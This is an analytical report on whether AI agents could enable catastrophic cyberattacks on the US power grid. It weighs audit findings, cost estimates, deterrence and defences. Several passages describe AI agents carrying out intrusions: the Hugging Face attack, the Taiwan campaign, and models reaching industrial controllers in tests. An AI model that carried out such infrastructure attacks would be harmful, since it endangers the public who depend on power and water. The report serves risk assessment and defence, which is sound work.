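This case shows that poor management can weaken several layers of a large company's security at once. No publicly known outage resulted, so it doesn't show what an attacker could have done with those weaknesses. The case is also old and extreme. The company had to improve its security as part of the settlement, and one case can't show how many other companies have similar problems today.

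### Rules that have yet to take full effect

NERC's roadmap proposes to strengthen the weakest areas. NERC staff started with 34 possible risks and narrowed them to 22 for full assessment. Buchanan reports that the 88 respondents to an industry survey ranked supply chains first, followed by malicious software and insiders. Attacks on AI tools came 18th. The ranking reflects opinions from July 2025, before the AI-led intrusions of 2026. Of the respondents, 43 complained that the list was too long.

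The roadmap mostly recommends basic precautions. NERC wants companies to require a second proof of identity, besides a password, from anyone who connects remotely to a low-impact system. It also wants better protection for messages sent over commercial telecommunications networks, and a study of whether low-impact systems need stricter rules on, for example, updates and equipment lists. Most of this work was still at an early stage in July 2026. The group working on proof of identity had started in May, and the telecommunications study had started in June.

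Separately, stricter rules for low-impact systems are coming. FERC issued its final rule on a revised standard, CIP-003-11, in March 2026, according to a list by MRO (2026), the regional organisation for the Midwest. FERC (2026) says the changes reduce the risk from a coordinated attack on many low-impact systems, partly by requiring companies to verify remote users. NERC notes that the revised standard suggests but does not require a second proof of identity.

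CIP-015, another new standard, requires companies to watch for unusual activity inside the networks of their more important systems, to detect intruders who have already got in. Older rules concentrate on the network boundary. FERC approved the latest version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, and companies must comply in stages.

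Such monitoring would add a defence that the AISI test ranges lacked. But NERC points out in its roadmap that monitoring tools can produce large numbers of unclear alerts at companies that don't know what equipment they have or how it normally communicates. The problems auditors have repeatedly found in how companies identify their systems could therefore also undermine monitoring under the new standard.

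### Why utilities report so few incidents

In 2025, utilities reported only one qualifying cyber incident under CIP-008, the incident-reporting standard for high- and medium-impact systems. RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026) adds that the industry's information-sharing centre received fewer reports than in any earlier year on record.

The low number is mildly reassuring, because a successful attack that disrupted a major control centre would be hard to hide and companies must also report some failed attempts. But the count has the same gaps as the public record of attacks, and an intrusion must meet the standard's definition to be included. FERC's 2023 audit lessons reminded companies to report incidents and attempts, which suggests that some had not. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* explains that a single event can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and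 definition. The count under one standard is therefore not a count of all attacks.

Most importantly, this count can leave out systems with a low rating or no rating. The intruders at the utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, went undetected for months. The AI-led intrusions that CISA described in November 2026 may lead to more reports for this year, but only if they reached systems that the standard covers.

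### Whether companies' defences fail independently

Repeated lapses in the same controls are some evidence that lapses at different sites are not independent, but they do not by themselves show that the sites will fail together. If 100 of 1,000 small sites neglected the same precaution, for example, the number of weak sites would be the same whether each owner made a separate mistake or all of them followed the same bad advice.

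The number of weak sites is harder to predict when the weaknesses share a cause. If the owners make separate mistakes, the number will stay fairly close to 100. If they all depend on one supplier, a mistake by that supplier could weaken all 1,000 sites at once. The audits include examples of both separate and shared weaknesses. One company's outdated firewall rules look like an isolated lapse. But several owners made a similar mistake about when a plant begins operation, and the shared control points directly connect companies that would otherwise be separate.

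AI agents make both kinds of weakness more important because they can look for the same lapse at many organisations at once. But weak security at many organisations doesn't mean a disturbance would spread between them. The standards mostly concern whether an intruder can get in and what the intruder can reach. They do not test whether the grid would survive the sudden loss of several generators, or how quickly staff could restore power by hand.

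Nobody can estimate the probability of simultaneous failure from the audit findings. That would require knowing which companies share a weakness, which suppliers they have in common and how much generation or demand each controls. NERC's staff faced a similar difficulty when they wrote the roadmap, because they often lacked objective data on how well companies across the industry had implemented their controls and relied on professional judgement instead.

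## How much larger a catastrophic attack would be than any on record

Nobody can tell from the audits how likely many sites are to fail at once, but researchers have estimated how large such a failure would have to be to count as a catastrophe. Matthew van der Merwe made this estimate in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. He estimates that a cyberattack would have to cut off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid had caused by then.

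The choice of $100 billion matters because AI developers and lawmakers use such figures to decide which dangers call for special safeguards, but their figures differ. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a companion report for GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) note that OpenAI tracks AI capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage, while California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion.

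### Working out the gap

The 2015 attack in Ukraine is the largest for which figures are public. It cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or a quarter of a day:

225,000 customers × 0.25 days = 56,250 customer-days

100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days

700 million ÷ 56,250 ≈ 12,000

The two units are not quite the same, because one customer may be a household or an office building. At 2.5 people per customer, the ratio falls to about 5,000. But six hours is the upper limit on the length of the outage, and accounting for customers who got their power back sooner raises the ratio again. GovAI's figure of four orders of magnitude is roughly right in either case.

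The comparison relies on Ukraine because the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). Weather does far more harm in the United States than the attackers did in Ukraine. *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, Knake's 2017 memo for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that 41 weather events cut power to 5.2 million US customers in 2016. Utilities reported three cyber incidents to the Department of Energy that year, and none affected customers.

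The gap between the scenario and past accidents is much smaller.

| Event | Without power | Length used | Person-days | Multiple of Ukraine 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 (attack) | 225,000 customers | 6 hours | 56,250 customer-days | 1 |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 (accident) | 50 million people | 16 hours | 33 million | 600 |
| $100 billion attack (GovAI's estimate) | 100 million people | 7 days | 700 million | 12,000 |

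The figures in the first two rows are too high because they assume that everyone waited the full time for power to return. The Iberian blackout affected half as many people as the scenario does. No grid accident of that size has kept nearly everyone without power for a week, so most of the remaining gap is in how long the outage lasts.

### Many skills and many targets

GovAI examined two broad ways of causing a $100 billion blackout and found no single technical bottleneck. The main constraint appears to be operational capacity, because an attacker would have to coordinate many capabilities against dozens to hundreds of targets.

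Computer worms copy themselves from machine to machine. Halstead and Righetti argue that less capable attackers can't launch destructive worms mainly because they lack one skill, writing unusually powerful exploits for widely used software. They estimate that a worst-case version of the NotPetya worm could have caused around $100 billion in damage, roughly ten times as much as the real one. If they are right, an attacker would need a much narrower set of skills to cause $100 billion in damage with a worm than to attack the grid.

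This makes the grid scenario hard for AI companies to test for. A model that takes over one controller in a laboratory has demonstrated one of the necessary skills, and no single test could show that a model had supplied them all. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically against it, because an AI system that let less skilled attackers cause that much damage through the grid would probably pose more serious risks in other areas first. This reasoning would hold even if the grid were badly defended.

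GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier, and thinks they may provide a more useful threshold. If damage rises in proportion to person-days without power, $10 billion corresponds to 70 million person-days, such as 10 million people losing power for a week. That is still about 1,200 times as many person-days as the Ukrainian attack caused. But $10 billion is also the upper estimate of what the 2003 blackout cost the United States, when no attacker was damaging equipment or obstructing repairs. An attack on this scale would need a cascade of a kind that has already occurred, whereas the $100 billion attack would also need something to delay the recovery.

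### The Lloyd's scenario of 2015

*Business Blackout*, published by the insurance market Lloyd's in 2015, describes a much-quoted scenario in which a cyberattack cuts power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, DC. Cambridge University's Centre for Risk Studies developed the scenario to test how insurers would cope. In the mildest version, 90% of the region has power again after two weeks, and the average person is without it for 3.78 days. Direct losses to businesses, households and public services come to about $61 billion, and the total loss to the US economy over five years comes to $243 billion.

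The Lloyd's estimate therefore covers about 350 million person-days, half as many as GovAI's, but more than twice the damage. GovAI's estimate comes to about $143 per person per day. The Lloyd's estimate comes to about $173 for direct losses alone and nearly $700 for the total, before any adjustment for inflation. Estimates can evidently vary several times over depending on how much of the later economic harm they include.

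A British estimate for a smaller attack is closer to the lower figures. Edward Oughton, an infrastructure researcher quoted by UK Construction Media, estimated that a cyberattack on London's electricity networks would affect at least 1.5 million people and cost about £111 million a day. That is at most £74 per person per day.

The Cambridge researchers assumed most of what people later quoted. They specified that the attackers had put 50 generators out of action, that the damage had set off a cascade across the region, and how quickly power had returned. To estimate the economic shock, they assumed that consumption and labour productivity fell by half wherever the power was off. The affected regions held 29.5% of the US population, and a quarter of a year has about 91 days:

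0.295 × (3.78 ÷ 91) × 0.5 ≈ 0.006

The result is a loss of about 0.6% of the country's consumption in that quarter. A model of the economy then takes this loss as an input, along with assumed shocks to exports and market confidence.

Calculations like these can show what a blackout would cost if it happened as assumed, but they provide no evidence that an attacker could cause it. Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but technologically possible, and said it was not a prediction. It placed the event within the 1-in-200 standard for what insurers must be able to withstand, but acknowledged that the history of cyber claims was too short to say much about likelihood.

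Others who use the numbers tend to leave out those cautions. Knake quotes the $243 billion directly after the actual cost of the 2003 blackout. He also says the Lloyd's analysis "concluded" that the attackers needed to disable only a small share of generators, when the researchers had built that share into the scenario.

### Why duration drives the cost

The Cambridge researchers ran three versions of the scenario. In the first two, 50 generators are damaged, but in the second the damage to each is worse and the outage lasts longer. In the third, 100 generators are damaged.

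| Version | Time until 90% have power | Average outage per person | Direct loss | Total loss over five years | Total loss per day of average outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 2 weeks | 3.78 days | $61 billion | $243 billion | $64 billion |
| Middle | 3 weeks | 8.08 days | $130 billion | $544 billion | $67 billion |
| Extreme | 4 weeks | 13.83 days | $223 billion | $1,024 billion | $74 billion |

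The total loss and the average outage length both more than double from the first version to the second. Most of the increase in losses is simply more days of losses at roughly the same daily rate. The rest comes from indirect losses, which grow faster than the outage does. Companies outside the region use up their stocks of parts and stop production. If the outage lasts long enough, some businesses move elsewhere and foreign investors move their money to other countries.

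The effect comes partly from an assumption, though. The researchers set the fall in market confidence at 5%, 10% and 20% in the three versions, so longer outages were bound to cost more per day. Direct losses rise in exact proportion to the length of the outage, at about $16 billion a day, although Lloyd's writes that each further day should cost a little less.

Short power cuts can also be expensive when there are enough of them. Lloyd's cites an estimate that interruptions cost the US economy about $96 billion a year (range $36 billion to $156 billion), two-thirds of it from interruptions of five minutes or less. A five-minute cut can ruin a production run. But a single large blackout causes that initial loss only once, and later losses depend on how quickly engineers restore power.

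Backup power is another reason the first hours of a blackout differ from the first week. Generators in hospitals and batteries in mobile phone masts keep essential services going at first. But the batteries run down within hours, and the generators need fuel deliveries, which are hard to arrange when filling stations have no power and the phones are failing. Water pumps and sewage works have the same weakness. A week-long blackout exhausts this backup, much of which is still unused if power returns the same evening.

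Recovery also depends on whether engineers trust their equipment. In the Lloyd's scenario, undamaged power stations stay offline because their owners don't know what destroyed the others and fear reconnecting. This detail is invented but realistic, since a similar fear led to the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. Government help might also be slow. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* argues that federal agencies need to coordinate better even in smaller incidents.

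A long outage must also affect a wide area to do much damage. The British power plant that went offline in July 2026 was down for four days, 16 times as long as the longest outage in Ukraine in 2015. But SecurityWeek infers that it was not a major plant, because the news took weeks to come out and the public would have noticed the loss of a major plant immediately.

### Why states able to attack may hold back

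Few attackers have ever had the operational capacity that GovAI describes. Halstead and Righetti measure this capacity in people, time and money, using a five-level scale adapted from the research organisation RAND. A well-known criminal group can mount an operation with about ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million. Iran or North Korea can mount one with 100 people, a year and $10 million. Operations at the top level involve 1,000 specialists, several years and as much as $1 billion. Only about five states can carry them out, according to a small survey of experts and forecasters.

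GovAI judges that these states may already be able to cause a $100 billion blackout, but that the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to restrain them outside an active conflict. The effect of better AI on the risk they pose is therefore unclear, since they may already have the capability and choose not to use it. Knake's view supports the point about retaliation. He expected the American public to demand a forceful response to an attack on the scale of the Lloyd's scenario, and thought conventional military action more likely than a cyberattack in return.

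Knake cites the head of the US National Security Agency, who told Congress in 2014 that China and a few other countries could probably shut down the American grid. No such attack has happened in the twelve years since. Deterrence may be the reason, but it is equally possible that the attack is harder than the agency head thought, or that no crisis has yet been serious enough to prompt one.

Deterrence also limits the size of attacks more than it prevents them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a model of a state that wants to do billions of dollars of damage while staying below the level that would clearly provoke retaliation. In the model, about a million customers lose power. At 2.5 people per customer and GovAI's implied $143 per person per day, a week-long outage would cost about $2.5 billion. Such an attacker would avoid the $100 billion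 scenario but might still carry out an attack far worse than those on Ukraine.

Such restraint depends on the attacker judging the consequences correctly. Knake warns that an attack could easily do much more damage than intended, because so many health and safety systems need electricity, and that even reconnaissance might accidentally disrupt fragile control systems.

It also depends on the victim finding out who was responsible. Knake expected the US government to be confident of the attacker's identity within weeks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI could help attackers hide their identity, which would weaken the threat of retaliation and make attacks more likely. Public attribution can be slow. Britain did not publicly blame Russia's security service for the December 2025 attacks in Poland until the following July.

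*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points out that small non-state groups may be more willing than governments to attack infrastructure because they are less accountable and have less reason to fear retaliation. The case for reassurance is that these groups currently lack the capacity for such an attack, and that the states capable of one mostly don't want to carry it out.

### How quickly the estimate could date

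AI could remove the second of those limits. If operational capacity means having 100 or 1,000 skilled people, the estimate holds only while an attacker needs people to do the work. A group of ten whose AI agents did most of the work, including the coordination, would have more capacity than its headcount indicates. GovAI's report also came out before the Taiwan campaign became public and before several governments warned of AI-led intrusions in November.

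Its companion report shows how quickly such judgements can become outdated. In a survey that ran from July 2025 to January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the powerful exploits that worms need. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among forecasters with strong track records. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a few months later, and by the time the report appeared in July, Halstead and Righetti thought both forecasts looked conservative. Coordinating attacks on hundreds of different sites is a broader task than writing exploits and may take longer to automate, but there is little reason to expect forecasts about it to be more reliable.

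The Center for AI Safety is much more pessimistic. It argues that AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish on its own could be a "new superweapon", as harmful to society as nuclear weapons and easier to acquire, and would upset the balance of power. It assumes that such attacks would succeed on a huge scale, which is the step GovAI found hardest. If they did, deterrence would offer much less protection, because many more groups would have the means to attack.

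GovAI's $100 billion threshold can also distract from smaller disasters. A count of economic damage would leave out most of what families lost when relatives died in the 2021 Texas storm. An attack that cut off one city's heating for a week in January could kill people and still cause less than $1 billion in economic damage.

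## Whether speed, persistence and parallelism defeat designed resilience

GovAI found that an attacker who wanted to cause a very large blackout would mainly lack enough skilled people, time and coordination. AI agents could make up some of that shortfall because they work quickly, don't tire, can run in large numbers, can try another method when one fails, and know something about most industrial equipment. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, conclude that autonomous cyber weapons create a "credible pathway to catastrophic risk". But every step along such a pathway has to work, and the traits that help an agent get into a network may not help it black out a region.

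### Speed

An agent's speed here means the time it takes to get from first access to its goal. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026) describes Booz Allen research in which an automated attacker took six minutes to achieve "full domain compromise", meaning control of the accounts and permissions across an organisation's network. A conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval to act, and would have had to cut that by 87% to match the attacker's time.

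Booz Allen did this research for a product it sells, and the research measured the takeover of a network and involved no physical equipment. But records of real intrusions also show fast attacks. Medairy and Turner cite an analysis by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which the fastest quarter of intruders began removing data within 1.2 hours, compared with 4.8 hours a year earlier. People carried out many of those intrusions, so the speed can't all be attributed to AI, but it's fairly safe to say that agents are fast inside computer networks.

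Autonomous AI agents strain the assumption that people will have time to notice an intruder, discuss a response and carry it out. How much this matters depends on which parts of the defence require people to act.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Relays and breakers disconnect faulty equipment | Tens of milliseconds |
| Frequency reaches its lowest point after the loss of a large generator | About 10 seconds |
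| Automated attacker takes over a network, in Booz Allen's research | 6 minutes |
| AI models reach a control network, in Booz Allen's laboratory | Just over 16 minutes |
| Operators must readjust the grid after losing a component | Within 30 minutes |
| Security team gets approval to respond, in Booz Allen's research | 45 minutes |
| Typical company installs a security update | 10 to 14 days |

A relay disconnects a short circuit just as quickly whether an intruder took six minutes or six months to cause it. Governors and load shedding also act without human approval. Once a cascade starts, its speed depends on the physics of the grid, so a faster intruder doesn't make it spread faster. However, automatic protection works well only if its settings are right, as the 2003 blackout showed.

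Speed does the most harm to decisions that take people between a few minutes and an hour, such as isolating a network or readjusting the grid after a failure. Medairy and Turner recommend making more of these decisions in advance. Software would quarantine suspicious files automatically, one person would confirm before it withdrew anybody's access, and people would still make the riskiest decisions, following an agreed plan. This suits an office, where somebody might lose an hour's work if the software isolated a healthy computer by mistake. In a control room, the same mistake could leave operators unable to see part of the grid, so engineers would have to decide beforehand what the software may cut off.

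### Persistence

Persistence is the ability to keep working towards a goal for days or months. In Sabin (2026), *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, Harry Thomas of Frenos said, "AI doesn't have the problem with patience," meaning that an agent inside an industrial network could map it without a human team's time constraints.

In publicly known cases, AI agents have sustained attacks for days. OpenAI's agents worked on their attack on Hugging Face for several days, and the Taiwan campaign lasted about four. Nobody has published a case of an agent staying hidden in a utility for months, as the group Volt Typhoon did. Governments can already pay people to carry out such long intrusions, so AI would mainly make them possible for attackers who can't afford to.

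A small utility may have counted on intruders losing interest in it, or on their moving to an easier target. That looks less safe now. But a long stay also gives defenders more chances to notice something. If the probability of detection on any one day is d, and the days are independent, then

P(undetected after n days) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If the daily chance of detection is 1%, an intruder has a 74% chance of lasting 30 days but only a 5% chance of lasting 300. The intruders at the utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, lasted more than 300 days, so they were either lucky or facing a daily chance of detection well below 1%. Persistence is therefore most useful where nobody is monitoring the network. Better monitoring makes it a liability, because automated monitoring can run for as long as an agent can. The new NERC standard on monitoring inside networks covers the more important sites, but not yet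 the many small ones.

### Parallelism

Parallelism means working on many targets at once. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they had a single target. CISA's November warning described attackers using agents to reach more organisations. In *CISA executive warns OT sector*, Kauffman reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, said the basics of defence still applied but attackers could now scale up in ways defenders weren't used to absorbing.

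Human attackers can also hit many sites at once. CERT Polska describes attackers who hit 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant on the same day, with only crude automation. With AI, such coordination would take less effort.

How much parallel attacks threaten designed resilience depends largely on whether sites fail independently. Suppose the success rate at any one site is 0.3, close to the average in the university tests on industrial controllers. If the sites are independent, attempts at 20 of them would succeed at six on average, but the chance of succeeding at five particular sites would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. If those five sites were identical in every way that mattered, success at one would mean success at all, and the chance would rise to 0.3. Parallelism therefore makes some damage somewhere much more likely, but it is far less useful to an attacker who needs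 a specific set of failures, unless the sites have a great deal in common.

Different equipment and local operation are therefore the best protection against it, but neither is complete. The strongest model in the university tests succeeded at least half the time on every controller, and the audits found that separate companies sometimes share a control point or a supplier. Keeping agents out also helps. In the analysis that CSIS published, Andrew Faulhaber points out that making many critical networks harder to enter makes it harder to cause simultaneous effects.

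Attacking many sites can also expose the attacker, because the first victim to notice can warn the others. The US government is trying to speed up these warnings. S&P Global reports that in July the government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses advanced AI to send defenders prioritised information about threats and fixes. Coordinating people is harder. Faulhaber notes that CISA is the national coordinator in a cyber emergency but has no clear authority to direct other agencies.

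### Adaptation to setbacks

An agent that meets an obstacle finds another way to the same goal. The automated script used in Poland could not do this. Claude did in the simulated water plant, and Townsend says the models in Booz Allen's industrial laboratory did too. CBINEWS describes a worm that researchers at the University of Toronto built with a freely available model from 2025. It moved through a test company network by itself and adjusted to the weaknesses it found.

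An unexpected device or an unfamiliar setting could stop an intruder for days, which has often helped defenders. This protection is weaker against agents but hasn't disappeared. Agents still failed in most of the university tests, and in Monterrey decent passwords were enough to keep Claude out of the industrial gateway.

Adapting also takes time and feedback, and each further attempt gives defenders another chance to notice. On a grid, an agent would also have to keep up with relays and generators to influence a cascade. Adapting can't overcome some barriers at all. An agent can't send a command to a valve that only a person can turn, however often it rewrites its code.

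### The dispute over expertise

Obscurity used to provide some protection for industrial equipment, but John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, argues that this protection is disappearing. He told reporters in August that only a few specialists used to understand such systems, but an attacker can now get that knowledge on demand and have agents do the work. According to CBINEWS, he expects groups a step below the most capable states to gain abilities that only those states used to have.

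Researchers at the security company Kaspersky see much less skill in actual attacks. They wrote that many attempts to interfere with industrial automation appear "timid, lazy, or clumsy", a remark quoted in Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*. The article goes further than Kaspersky and argues that attackers need to understand the machinery to cause serious damage rather than a nuisance.

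It compares two cases in Israel. In one, an intruder who understood refrigeration used the controls of a food producer's refrigeration system to destroy its compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In the other, malicious software aimed at water treatment and desalination plants did nothing, because an error made it delete itself before it reached any equipment.

The comparison is suggestive but less clear-cut than the article makes it. The software for the water plants deleted itself because of a programming mistake, which is not evidence of how well its makers understood water treatment. Parts of the code meant to communicate with industrial equipment were also unfinished, which fits the argument better. But some physical disruption takes little expertise, so obscurity probably never protected the most exposed sites very well. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief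 overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) reports that a student in Taiwan stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by sending a false alarm over the railway's radio system, and that intruders changed equipment settings at some of five Polish water facilities.

Hultquist and Kaspersky can both be right, because Kaspersky describes attacks that have already happened and Hultquist describes what attackers can now obtain. They still disagree about how much general knowledge helps an attacker at a particular plant. Such knowledge was enough for Claude to recognise the gateway in Monterrey and for the strongest model in the university tests to upset simple processes, which supports Hultquist. But an agent with only general knowledge wouldn't know which alarms the staff at one plant take seriously or what somebody rewired there ten years ago.

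Earlier researchers expected the benefits to go mostly to attackers who were already skilled. Cary and Cebul, in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, thought that modelling an industrial process with machine learning might help advanced groups fail less often, making "the good attackers better". Today's language models seem to help less skilled attackers too, at least with the parts of an attack that resemble ordinary computer work.

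To trigger a cascade, an attacker would also need to know how the whole grid is loaded at a given moment and how thousands of protective settings interact, which no equipment manual contains. Grid operators and governments have far better access to this data than attackers do, yet even ENTSO-E's experts took months to explain the Iberian blackout. The US Energy Department already uses AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

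### Where the argument thins out

The evidence is strongest for getting in and becomes thinner at every later stage.

| Property | Getting in | Disturbing a process | Spread | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Real intrusions and tests | Laboratory tests | Relays already act faster | No evidence |
| Persistence | Several days in real networks | No direct evidence | No clear effect | Could hinder repairs, but no public case |
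| Parallelism | Real intrusions | No evidence with AI | Could add initial failures, but untested | Could stretch repair crews, but untested |
| Adaptation | Real intrusions and tests | Laboratory tests, with many failures | No clear effect | No evidence |
| Expertise | Helped in Monterrey, where the login failed | Laboratory tests on simple processes | Knowledge of whole grids untested | No evidence |

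Parallelism is the only one of the five that is directly relevant to how far failures spread, because it could increase the number of initial failures. The outage records show a total of about 1.4 outages for each initial one, though simultaneous failures could lead to more. The total also depends on how heavily the grid is loaded, how its relays are set and what its operators do, and no published test has shown an agent changing any of these on a grid.

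Restoring service can take much less time than restoring the computers that run it. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article contributed by the equipment maker Siemens Energy, contrasts the 15 minutes in which AI can exploit a weakness with the months that utilities take to recover. In 2015, Ukrainian customers got their power back within hours, long before the companies had fully restored their control systems. A utility can spend months rebuilding its computers while its customers have power the whole time, but it would cope badly with a second failure during those months.

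CBINEWS quoted Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI as saying that AI weapons will disable the safety systems of critical infrastructure and cause physical disasters. This could happen, but no publicly reported intrusion shows an AI agent disabling a safety system.

### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same five properties. An AI model can read alerts all night, examine thousands of programs at once and explain how an old controller works to someone who has never seen one. Defenders should also know their own systems better than any intruder, although Medairy and Turner observe that many organisations don't.

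So far AI has been much better at finding weaknesses than at getting them fixed. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview and then planned to add around 150 more, among them power and water companies. Participants found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure*. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

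Repair is especially slow in operational technology, where known flaws can stay open for years (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). Even if a model writes a fix in a minute, a power station may have to wait until its next maintenance shutdown to install it.

Anthropic is trying to deal with this through companies that already serve the operators. Its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, announced on 8 October 2026, provides AI models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to 11 founding partners, including the industrial security company Dragos and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their customers' systems. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company's statement that infrastructure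 is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix" and reports that the company will start with a small group to learn which methods work.

This plan is sensible but has no published results yet. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not said how the partners would test and install fixes without interrupting a utility's service, or who would pay for the computing. The question of payment matters most to small water systems, which have the weakest defences and the least money. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Daybreak for America offers the company's models to water systems, electricity providers and local governments, and includes a pilot scheme to train state and local defenders. Both companies sell the models they are offering, so independent measurements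 of the benefit would be valuable.

Automated response will probably arrive later than automated searching. Ryan Whelan, who leads cyber intelligence at Accenture, told reporters in August that groups of AI agents defending networks on their own might be a year or more away. He expected attackers to have such groups first because they don't mind breaking things. Operators have to be more careful, which is a lasting disadvantage in operational technology, where a wrong response can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent.

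Putting AI into control systems also creates risks. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns that a model of an industrial process can become less accurate over time, and that AI can lead people to bypass safety procedures. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) says that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor their operational networks, though Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring. The Carnegie Endowment think tank's *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) similarly concludes that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than operators can protect against the risks. If many utilities bought the same defensive model, a fault in it could become a common-cause failure, as CrowdStrike's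 faulty update did in 2024.

### Manual operation, isolation and rehearsal

The oldest defences are the least affected by an agent's abilities, because they don't depend on being faster or smarter than the agent. Dubber and Lazar call this analogue resilience and recommend it alongside AI defences and political agreements.

Manual operation can work well as a fallback, as it did at a water plant in Minot, North Dakota. In March 2026, staff found ransomware on the system that monitors and controls the plant. They ran the plant by hand for about 16 hours while they prepared a replacement server, and the city said the water stayed safe throughout, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT. Their work would have been much the same if an AI agent had installed the ransomware.

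Manual operation is hard to sustain. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain it for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) takes the figure from an industry coalition campaigning for more investment in security. Some of the other 85% could presumably run part of their service for longer. No attack in Ukraine is known to have left customers without power or heating for as long as 48 hours, but the week in GovAI's $100 billion estimate is far longer.

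Manual operation may also restore only part of the output. Mackay Sugar, an Australian company, stopped milling after a cyberattack in June 2026. Two days later it was crushing a limited amount of cane under manual control at one mill, but it did not report that all three mills were running until 26 June, more than two weeks after the attack. A hospital can't wait that long for water, so a utility needs to know in advance which customers it could still serve with reduced output.

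People running equipment by hand need readings they can trust. Help Net Security reports that in attacks on American industrial controllers this year, intruders changed the data on operators' screens. Gauges on the equipment itself, and staff who can get to them, avoid this problem, but both cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

Isolation limits what an agent can reach. SANS, which trains industrial security staff, says the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" where companies had structured their networks well, and it attributes the difference to network structure more than to tools or staffing. Isolation is one of the few defences that weaken several of the five properties at once, because it slows an agent, makes persistence riskier and leaves fewer routes to try when the agent adapts. But progress on isolation is poor. Geller (2026), in *Internet exposure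 of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, reports that the number of industrial devices reachable from the internet was still rising in October, despite a year of attacks and warnings.

Parallelism puts the most pressure on recovery. After a storm, utilities borrow crews from neighbours that the storm missed, but they could not do so if simultaneous attacks left those neighbours needing every crew themselves. The CrowdStrike outage was a mild example, because each computer had to wait for a technician to repair it. A utility needs to borrow fewer people if it has spare controllers, saved copies of their programs and staff who have practised reloading them.

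Rehearsals also reveal faults that are not apparent in written plans. Failed black starts and telephone links slowed the restoration of power after the 2025 Iberian blackout, even though nobody was interfering. Faulhaber expects a large attack to disrupt communications too, so he wants the US government to set up an operations centre where agencies can coordinate in person. He also recommends regular exercises with the companies that own the infrastructure. Those exercises would be more useful if they continued after the intruder was detected and required participants to restore a service with some of their computers and telephones switched off.
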